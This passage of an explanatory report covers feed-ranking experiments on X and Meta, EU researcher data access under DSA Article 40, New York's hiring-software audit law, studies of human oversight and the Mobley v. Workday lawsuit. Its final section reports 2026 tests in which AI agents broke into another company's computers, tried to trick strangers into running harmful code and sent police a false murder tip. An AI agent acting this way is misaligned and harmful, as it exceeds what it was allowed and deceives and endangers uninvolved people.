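The result is compatible with Meta's studies. Meta replaced the whole ranking, which reduced some harmful posts and increased others, while Piccardi and colleagues moved only posts they expected to inflame people. Their experiment shows that the position of those posts matters, but not how many of them X's own program promotes, or why.

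*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, which Germain Gauthier and colleagues published in Nature in February 2026, addresses that question more directly. X lets users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers could compare the two without altering the feed themselves. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to one or the other for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and moved towards conservative positions on several subjects, including the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

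The group found a likely reason for this difference. The ranked feed promoted conservative posts, pushed down posts from traditional news outlets, and led people to follow conservative activists. People kept following those accounts after they turned the ranking off. This may also help explain why Meta's experiment, which only turned the ranking off, found no change in opinions, but it is not proof, because X and Facebook rank posts differently and X had a new owner by 2023. Feelings towards the other party did not change significantly in either direction, so the study supports a shift in opinions about particular issues more than a rise in hostility.

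### Who controls a feed

A plug-in that only records can catch a company's mistakes, as Ad Observer did with the missing political ads, but it cannot easily separate the program's effects from the user's choices. An experiment can, and the trial on X shows that ranking changes what people read and whom they follow. Users who pick their own accounts therefore still do not fully control their feeds.

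The emergency measures of 2020 complicated the experiment, but they are the best evidence here that Meta has control over its algorithm. Meta wanted less misinformation in its feed, changed the ranking, and got less. In Chin and colleagues' terms, it could set that goal and achieve it. Since Meta could do this in an emergency, it cannot plausibly blame an uncontrollable algorithm for what its feed shows at other times, though it may have commercial reasons for going back to the old ranking.

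The browser experiment also shows that someone other than the company can control the order of posts. For ten days, the volunteers let a group of academics order their posts, and they could have let a newspaper or software firm of their choice do it instead. X still supplied the posts and could have broken the plug-in at any time by changing its website.

Plug-ins and feed experiments cannot reveal which goals a company's managers gave the ranking program, what the managers learned from their own tests, or who approved a change. That information is in internal records, which outsiders have had to get through leaks, lawsuits or the company's goodwill.

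## The European right to obtain platform data

The European Union passed the Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2022. Article 40 of the act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give researchers data, including internal records such as which posts a program showed to which users. Researchers have been able to apply for these records since October 2025, but by mid-September 2026 regulators had approved no applications.

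The new right arrived while companies were closing other sources of data. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta shut CrowdTangle a year later, according to Boutopoulou's *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026).

### Public and internal data

Article 40 covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as very large. There are about 25, including social networks, online shops, Google and Bing, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). The Commission recently added ChatGPT, classing it as a search engine because the law has no category for very large AI services.

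Paragraph 12 of the article covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. A researcher applies directly to the company, which must provide access without undue delay and, where technically possible, in real time. Academics and staff of non-profit groups both qualify. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it.

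Paragraph 4 covers non-public data. The European Commission (2025) gives examples in its delegated act, which sets out the detailed rules for this procedure. The examples include what individual users saw and did, the data used to personalise their recommendations, advertising prices and the results of the company's own tests. Only a "vetted researcher" can obtain this data, and a regulator has to approve both the person and the project. The researcher can be based anywhere in the world, as *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* points out, but the research has to concern risks in the EU.

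### What counts as a systemic risk

Both paragraphs are open only to research on "systemic risks". The law never defines the term in a sentence. Roughly, it means harm to society that can come from the way a very large service works or from the way people use it. The text published by the Council of the EU (2022) lists four groups:

1. the spread of illegal content;
2. harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression, media pluralism and non-discrimination;
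3. harm to public debate, elections and public security;
4. harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children, or people's physical and mental well-being.

The last three groups include foreseeable as well as actual harm, so a researcher does not have to prove that harm has already occurred. Paragraph 4 also covers research on whether a company's measures against these risks work.

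Most of the earlier studies of feeds would fit on this list. The Amsterdam group's question about how much news people see on Facebook, for example, bears on media pluralism. But a linguist who wants to know how slang spreads on TikTok would have to connect that question to one of the listed dangers.

### From application to data

Suppose a psychologist in Lyon wants to know whether Instagram shows more posts about extreme dieting to teenagers who linger over one. She needs records of what individual users saw, so she must use paragraph 4. She applies through the Commission's online portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises the DSA. The Irish coordinator decides, because Instagram's owner, Meta, has its European base in Ireland. She can apply to it directly or to the French coordinator, which makes an initial assessment and passes the application on.

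A researcher requesting data must show that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests and has disclosed her funding. She must also show that she can keep the data secure, that she needs the data and the period of access she has requested, that she will use the data to study systemic risks or the measures against them, and that she will publish her results free of charge.

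If the coordinator accepts all seven points, it sends Meta a "reasoned request" that sets the date and conditions of access. Meta can ask for changes only on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that handing the data over would create serious weaknesses in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to give the researcher what she needs. The coordinator then considers how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the conditions of access already prevent it. Meta cannot refuse simply because disclosure would be bad for business, though commercial concerns can lead to stricter conditions.

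If Meta still objects, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator does not have to take part.

| Step | Longest time |
|---|---|
| Coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days |
| Company asks for changes | 15 days |
| Coordinator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| Company asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
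| Mediation | 40 working days |

The 145 working days take 29 weeks, so with the other 30 days the psychologist could wait nearly eight months before she sees any data. The coordinator can also extend the first step if it gives reasons. A company that thinks she isn't entitled to any data may be able to challenge the request under Irish broadcasting law, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

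For sensitive records, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, a protected computer system on which the psychologist can analyse the data without receiving a copy. Its operator must give each researcher a personal login, keep records of access and provide enough computing power. Meta must supply codebooks that explain the data, and it may not forbid standard analytical tools unless the request says so.

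Either Meta or an outside organisation can run this system. If Meta runs it, its staff might be able to see from the access records which analyses the psychologist tries before she publishes. An outside operator would be better for research that could embarrass the company.

### The rejected TikTok request

*If at first you don't succeed*, a March 2026 post by Goanta and Iamnitchi on the DSA Observatory blog, described one of the first real applications for platform data. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities wanted to study how people made money from political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Hidden payments to influencers and political live streams seemed to have given some candidates an unfair advantage in that election.

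They asked for public posts that TikTok's faulty research interface did not reliably provide. They also asked for internal material, including user-reported posts, records of sharing outside the platform, and TikTok's guidelines for enforcing its rules.

The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. On 19 February 2026 the Irish coordinator, the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, told them that they had failed on five of the seven points. The regulator apparently accepted the other two, the disclosure of funding and the purpose of the research, so the vagueness of "systemic risk" was not the reason the application failed.

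The team did not prove that its members were researchers, although they worked full time at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the authority that made the decision. Ireland accepts only English and Irish, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. The burden of proof was entirely on the team, so the missing proof counted against them even though the regulator could probably have confirmed their status on a university's website.

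They had also not said enough about their independence from commercial interests. The delegated act asks for a declaration, but Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA*, a set of answers for applicants, warns that disclosing commercial interests is not enough. It is hard to prove that one has no such ties, so an applicant might have to go through her past grants and consulting work and explain why none of them affects the project.

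The team's plans for security and confidentiality followed standards that had satisfied the funders of their earlier research. But the regulator has to judge a plan against the particular data requested and the damage a leak could do, so a plan that is good enough for a survey of 500 volunteers may not adequately protect posts that users have reported to TikTok.

Another failure concerned the choice of data and the period it covered. Applicants have to justify requesting data that is available elsewhere, for instance with evidence that the other source is unreliable. To gather such evidence, a team could look up 500 known posts through TikTok's interface and record how many are missing. Requests for internal records are harder to justify because applicants have to explain why they need something they have never seen. Companies are supposed to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but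 in September Weller still found these highly superficial.

Finally, the team did not explain well enough what it would publish and how it would protect users' data. Applicants must settle this before they know what they will find. An anonymous account of how a well-known influencer earned money from a campaign is much harder to promise than a table of totals.

Goanta and Iamnitchi largely blame themselves. They treated the application like a grant proposal, and now see it as a legal procedure that needs the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A strict standard is reasonable for records of what millions of people read and shared, but marking applicants down for the language of a document protects nobody. The regulator could have asked for a translation. The team also had little guidance to follow. MLex reported the regulator's guidance for applicants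 only on the day after the refusal, in *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026).

### Forty-nine applications and no approvals

Regulators had expected many more applications. In spring 2025, 116 researchers answered Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), and 103 of them planned to apply within a year. They expected to submit 602 applications in total, 448 of them in the first six months, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran.

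By 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the process opened, coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications, according to *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), the European Commission's account of a meeting between officials and the platforms. The surveyed researchers alone had planned about nine times as many for the first six months, though many of them had probably underestimated the work involved. Most of the applications were for social media data, on subjects such as illegal content, transparency in advertising and AI features. A Commission official said that nobody had yet obtained access, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026).

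Weller reported in September that coordinators had still not approved any application for non-public data. The ordinary deadline of 80 working days, counted from 19 May, fell around 10 September, so by then it had passed for all 49 applications. The coordinators must have refused these applications, sent them back or given themselves more time, unless the researchers withdrew them.

Ireland's regulator has most of the work because it oversaw 15 of the 25 services designated by autumn 2025. In the survey, those services accounted for 317 of the 448 applications planned for the first six months. The regulator encourages researchers in the EU to apply through their own national coordinators, which then share the early checks, but it still makes the final decisions.

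Regulators have reason to take their time, because a company may well go to court over the first approval, and if the regulator lost, later applicants could suffer too. Coordinators now discuss an application with the researchers over several rounds, according to Bruns, so a team with papers in the wrong language may be able to correct them. But a study of an election is much less useful in practice if the data arrives after the next election.

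### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

The Commission, not the national coordinators, is ultimately responsible for punishing companies that withhold data. Its cases so far concern the public data covered by paragraph 12. It has opened proceedings against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok that partly concern access to this data, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). AliExpress offered commitments, which the Commission made binding in June 2025.

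In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. Part of the fine concerned researchers' access to data, and the rest concerned X's paid blue check marks and its archive of advertisements. The Commission objected that X's terms forbade eligible researchers to collect public data automatically, and that its application process created unnecessary obstacles for them.

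In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. Companies can respond to such findings before the Commission makes a final decision. Meta disagreed and said it had already changed its data tools. TikTok said that relaxing its safeguards would bring the DSA into conflict with EU data protection law, and asked regulators to explain how to comply with both.

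TikTok has a point, because European law protects personal data even in public posts. But Article 40 already requires researchers to show that they can protect such data. The need to protect personal data can justify conditions on access, but not supplying incomplete data. The European Commission has largely answered TikTok's question for internal records. Its delegated act treats paragraph 4 as a legal obligation, which gives a company a lawful basis for handing over the personal data that a coordinator requests.

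None of this guarantees that a particular researcher will get data. The Commission looks for a pattern of violations and does not give an opinion on individual refusals, so a university team that X turns away can complain and still be without data when its funding ends.

### What the law changes for researchers

If coordinators start approving applications, researchers will be able to use platforms' own records, which can cover phones and millions of users. In earlier research, the Amsterdam plug-in did not work on phones, and the analysis of who saw which companies' posts used data from only 77 people. Companies also have to provide changelogs, which are records of changes to their systems. These should show changes like Meta's emergency ranking of 2020, which made that year's election experiment harder to interpret.

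Article 39 of the DSA requires very large platforms to keep a public archive of all their advertisements, including the main criteria that advertisers used to choose their audience. This helps with a problem that New York University's researchers faced, because Facebook's archive of political advertisements had left those criteria out.

The company still compiles the data and may leave something out by mistake or on purpose. Researchers can check the data against what volunteers see, as the New York group did. But a personalised feed is not public, even if every post in it is, so paragraph 12 does not clearly protect a plug-in that records the feed. A company could still threaten a group like AlgorithmWatch over the company's terms of use.

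The meaning of "data" is also disputed. The law does not define the word, and platforms tend to read it as ready-made sets of anonymous totals, according to a summary of *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026). On that reading, TikTok's internal guidelines would not count as data. The Commission's examples of data support a broader reading, since they include information on how companies moderate content.

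Findings from internal data will also be hard for others to check. Vetted researchers may not share the data with a journal's reviewers or with colleagues outside the approved team. The Amsterdam group, by contrast, had planned to let a doubtful reviewer see the data needed to check a result. Repeating a vetted study requires a new application, and a study of several platforms requires a separate application for each.

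### Experiments on the live system

Article 40 gives researchers a right to data but no right to change what a platform does. They can ask for the results of a company's A/B tests, in which it shows different versions of a feature to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do, but they can learn only about changes the company chose to test. If a platform has tested whether larger pictures keep people scrolling, a researcher may find out how much longer they scroll, but she won't learn the effect of hostile political posts if the company never tried moving them in the feed.

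Records of ordinary use, however many users they cover, are a poor substitute for testing because it is hard to separate a program's effects from its users' choices. Regulators have extra powers under paragraph 3 to make a company explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them, but the paragraph does not let them order a test on a researcher's behalf.

Article 38 of the law also makes one kind of experiment easier. It requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict what someone is like or will do. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to the profiled or unprofiled feed, much as Gauthier and colleagues did with X's ranked and chronological feeds. In principle, the researchers could then apply for records of what volunteers in both groups saw, including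 on their phones.

That would test only the alternative the platform offers. To move particular posts up or down, researchers still need either a browser plug-in, like the one Piccardi and colleagues used on X, or the company's help, which the DSA does not require it to give.

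## Hiring software, yearly audits and human reviewers

Many employers use software to sort job applications. A typical program compares each CV with the job description and gives the recruiter a score or a ranked list. Applicants near the bottom may never hear back, and may not know that a program scored them.

New York City requires employers to have hiring software audited for bias every year, and the EU has passed a law requiring that people be able to oversee and overrule it. The audits began in 2023, so researchers have been able to check what employers did. The evidence on human review comes mostly from experiments.

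### What New York's law covers

New York City began to enforce Local Law 144 of 2021 on 5 July 2023. The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to choose people for jobs or promotions in the city. They must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, post the results on their websites and tell candidates that they use the tool. The city can fine violators between $500 and $1,500 a day.

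A tool of this kind uses machine learning or similar statistics to produce a simple output, such as a score or a rank. The law covers it only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that happens in three situations:

- the employer relies on the output alone;
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- the employer lets the output overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's opinion.

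Coverage therefore depends on how an employer uses the software. Suppose two companies buy the same program. One gives its score 40% of the weight and gives 30% each to experience and an interview, so it must have the program audited. The other gives the score 30% and the others 35% each, so it does not. Someone who applies to both companies gets the same score but has the law's protection only at the first.

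The duties fall on employers because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. But those companies usually hold the model and training data, so an employer may hire an auditor who cannot examine either. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access a program and what evidence to collect.

### How the impact ratio works

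The audit centres on one number for each group of applicants:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the program passes 240 of the men and 120 of the women on to a recruiter. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. If the program had passed eight more women, their selection rate would have been 32% and their ratio exactly 0.8.

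Auditors must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so a company can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the program without breaking this law, though it may be breaking others.

Many programs score applicants without rejecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide a large difference at the top of the list, as in this invented example:

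| | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Scored above the median | 520 | 480 | 0.92 |
| Among the 100 highest scores | 80 | 20 | 0.25 |

The employer would publish 0.92, but if its recruiters read only the first hundred applications, a woman's application is a quarter as likely to be read as a man's.

Employers that use the same program may combine their figures for an audit, which can also hide a problem at one of them. For example, the program might select 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women at one firm, and 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women at the others. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is then 0.5 at the first firm but 0.95 in the pooled audit.

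The law does not require auditors to test for discrimination by age or disability, and it lets them leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the choice of groups and the reliability of the data among the law's weak points. They run a company that sells audits, so they have an interest in stricter ones, but the gaps are easy to confirm from the rules.

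The ratio is useful as a warning that someone should look more closely, but a low ratio does not prove that a program is unfair, because the groups may differ in qualifications that the job really needs. Even a perfect ratio does not show that a program chooses well, since one that picked names at random would score close to 1 with enough applicants.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a determined job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

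The students did not apply for jobs, so they could have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample was also mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, which may behave differently from employers such as supermarkets.

These figures don't show how many employers are breaking the law. An employer with no visible audit may not use such software, or may have decided that the law does not cover its software. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the audit where it is hard to find, or paid for one and withheld a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell an employer that breaks the law from one that the law does not cover.

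The study doesn't establish what share of employers using a covered tool had posted an audit. The share would be 100% if only the 14 employers with audits used such a tool, but only about 10% if half of the 267 did.

When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Wright and colleagues see this as a sign that the law makes some employers consider whether they need the software at all.

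Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule, which is suspiciously few. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fail the rule, though the software in the published audits may have been fair. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

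Employers have a good financial reason not to publish bad audit results. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a low published ratio is evidence for anyone who wants to sue. The published audits therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is. The law makes this worse by setting no minimum ratio, so an employer with a bad result gains no legal benefit from fixing the program before publishing.

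Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any program that turns applicants' data into a score or rank, however the employer says it uses the result. They would also require employers to file their audits in one public place and report the same ratios for human recruiters. Without that comparison, an applicant who sees a ratio of 0.75 cannot know whether a person would have treated her group better or worse.

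### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of its work in December 2025. The department had found one problem among 32 companies. State auditors found 17 possible violations that it had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

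Relying on complaints was bound to work badly, because people who do not know that a program scored them cannot complain about it. Similarly, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

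More inspections will help only if inspectors can find out how an employer uses its software. A simple fix would be to make every large employer file a yearly statement of which programs it uses to screen applicants and how much weight it gives them, even if it uses none. Failing to file would then be a violation in itself.

Colorado's attorney general adopted rules in November 2026 for a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. If a program scores or ranks a candidate and the employer looks at the result before or while deciding, the rules presume that the result materially influenced the decision. To rebut this, the employer would have to prove that the score counted for little, whereas in New York it can escape the law by deciding so itself. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, expects that employers will need evidence of what else the recruiter considered,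 how much time she had and whether she had the authority to disagree.

### When a score counts as the decision

The same excuse arises under European law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the program recommends.

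The Court of Justice of the European Union made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her credit score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that it supplied scores while its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the customer "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

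The court wanted to close a gap in people's rights. The bank made the final decision but did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but claimed that it had not made any decision, so each could have referred the woman to the other.

The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning also applies to hiring software from an outside vendor. If recruiters reject nearly everyone who scores below 60, the program has in effect made those rejections, even if a recruiter issues them. The court did not say how strongly a company must draw on a score for the ruling to apply, so borderline cases will need evidence of how often recruiters depart from it.

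Employers often do not realise they are in this position. The British data regulator, whose rules grew out of the same regulation, spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many of those that automate recruitment probably make some decisions without meaningful human involvement, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the EU's data protection authorities have chosen automated recruitment as the subject of their joint enforcement action for 2027.

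### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further than the data protection rules by setting requirements for the reviewer's position. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The reviewer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. She must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should lead a person to reject it.

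The EU AI Act classes many recruitment programs as high-risk, including ones that filter applications or evaluate candidates, though Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system used in employment is high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

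The AI Act mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a law to do with a psychological bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss the legal consequences in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. In practice, a recruiter can know about automation bias and still have no way to tell which of today's 200 scores is wrong. She would need time to read some of the applications herself, and an employer that bought the software to save that time may not give it to her.

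### Do reviewers correct a biased program?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this on 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 members of the public play the part of applicants. As a stand-in for doing a job, the applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. As a stand-in for repaying a loan, they received a sum of money and chose how much to pay back.

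The researchers then trained programs to use personal details to predict who would do well. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" version used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times, with the fair program, the generic one or no program. Those who played employers earned more if the person they hired had done more sums. The researchers told everyone who used the generic program that it took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

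Professionals given the generic program followed it as often as those given the fair one. Without a program, professionals tended to favour women. With the fair program that tendency disappeared, and with the generic program they favoured men. The generic program also made them less likely to choose Italians. Human review therefore did not prevent discrimination, even though the reviewers had received an explicit warning.

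The professionals, however, often did not follow the program. When it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a program's advice, rather than automation bias.

A program that influences recruiters only weakly can still do harm if it always favors the same group. Suppose it ranks the man above the woman in each of 1,000 pairs of equally good candidates, and its influence leads recruiters to choose the man 55% of the time. They hire 550 men and 450 women, which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.82. This would pass the four-fifths rule, and no single decision would look odd.

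The experiment discouraged correction because most of the professionals would have earned more by always following either program, even the generic one. Real recruiters can face the same conflict. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own idea of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule a program. The stakes were only a few euros, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in a real personnel department.

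An experiment published in November 2026 tested doctors instead of recruiters. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes how researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped to classify heart sounds, then lowered its accuracy in steps from 90% to 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

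The AI was always wrong at the end, so every correct answer the physicians gave then went against its advice. They therefore rejected that advice more often than not, though Neely stresses that they did not do so reliably. They corrected many errors without noticing that the whole system had failed. This matters for a company because a reviewer who quietly fixes a few bad scores does not alert anyone that the program should be withdrawn.

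Some of the physicians had to form their own opinion before they saw the AI's answer, which is a commonly proposed safeguard, but it did not help. In the last stage, these physicians were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The experiment was small, 38% of the participants were still in training, and few real programs fail so completely. The result still gives employers a reason to test this safeguard before they rely on it.

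### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules like these can do harm as well as fail. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) describes his review of 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green found that the policies often assume people can do things that the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. The promise of a human reviewer also reassures the public, so an agency can adopt a flawed system that it might otherwise have had to reject. If something goes wrong, the reviewer can take the blame, as the test driver in Tempe did.

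Green proposes making institutions, rather than individual reviewers, responsible for oversight. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of human review works. The public would get a say before the system went into use.

One reply is that human oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites child welfare specialists in Britain who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. The article also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The specialists probably did better because they had information about the families that the algorithm lacked. The article proposes requiring tests of oversight by law, which is close to what Green wants.

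Rebecca Crootof and her co-authors gave a different reply in 2023, which Crick also summarises. A person in the loop may serve purposes other than catching errors, such as slowing a process down, giving reasons or taking responsibility. A rejected applicant may want somebody to listen to her explain a gap in her CV, and a reviewer can do that without being good at spotting bias. This is a fair defence of keeping people involved, but it doesn't support a company's claim that having reviewers proves its software does not discriminate.

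Green's critique is strongest where the reviewer sees only what the program shows her. California's No Robo Bosses Act, which the governor signed in September 2026, may run into this problem. From July 2027, an employer that relies primarily on software to discipline or dismiss someone must have a person corroborate the output first. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) raises the question of what this check achieves if the person uses the software's own numbers. A manager who confirms that a warehouse worker was slow by looking at the same productivity score hasn't corroborated the output. She would have to find out whether, for example, the worker's scanner was broken that week.

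In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar view in September 2026. In a passage quoted by Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, it found that putting a person in the loop does not by itself make human involvement meaningful. The committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach her own objective view. Crick adds that the reviewer also needs permission, power and time to act on it. Employers could check this cheaply by adding a few deliberately wrong scores to a recruiter's queue and counting how many she catches.

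### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit may decide whether a software vendor is liable for how its customers screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man over 40, sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that its software discriminated against applicants by race, age and disability. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software.

American employment law mainly regulates employers, and Workday had not considered hiring Mobley, so his lawyers had to fit the company into another category. The court rejected their argument that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But it accepted that Workday could be its customers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting candidates or moving them forward, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool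 to Proceed* (2026). As in the SCHUFA ruling, a company that supplied a score could not avoid the law simply by saying that somebody else made the decision.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a lenient standard at that stage. More than 15,000 people have since joined. Workday has also argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over a practice merely because it has an unequal effect. Two federal appeals courts share that view, according to HR Dive.

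On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge, in two filings, to break up the collective action and to refuse the plaintiffs permission to sue as a class, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". Its customers choose which features to switch on and how to configure them, and their recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000 people.

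The argument about configuration is serious. If one employer hides low-scoring applicants and another ignores the scores, the same software has affected their applicants differently, and a single trial could not easily cover both uses. For much the same reason, whether New York's law covers a tool depends on how an employer uses it.

The argument about missing evidence is weaker as a defence of the software, because applicants cannot see whether a program scored them. Workday and its customers keep those records. The data the plaintiffs obtained from Workday also contains no ages, so their expert could not analyse age. An impact ratio for older applicants would help, but Local Law 144 does not require one.

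Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This proves little, because people join such a lawsuit after employers turn them down. Their experiences would look alike even if the software had doubled the rejection rate for older applicants. A useful comparison would need the records of everyone who applied, including those who were hired.

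If Workday is right that it decided nothing, responsibility falls on its customers. They may reply that they relied on a product whose workings they could not inspect, and the recruiter who clicked "reject" may say that she followed the ranking. The British Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to identify the risks.

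Making vendors liable would not excuse employers, because an agent and the company it acts for can both be responsible. They also control different things. Workday can test its software on data from many employers, while an employer can decide how much the software's score counts and whether anyone reads the lowest-ranked applications.

Judge Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. She has not yet ruled on whether the software discriminated or whether Workday in fact acted as an agent. If she breaks up the collective action, the people who joined it could still sue individually, but each would first have to find out whether the software had scored them.

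## AI agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026

An AI agent acts on its own, whereas hiring software gives a recruiter a score and usually leaves the next step to her. In tests during the summer of 2026, agents running on models from OpenAI and Anthropic did things nobody had asked them to do. They broke into another company's computers, tried to trick strangers into running harmful code, and sent a police department a false tip about a murder.

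### How an AI agent works

An AI agent consists of a language model, a goal, a set of tools and a loop. Ordinary software sends the model the goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, and the model outputs an action. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which outputs the next action. The loop can run for thousands of steps, until the model signals that it has finished or its budget runs out.

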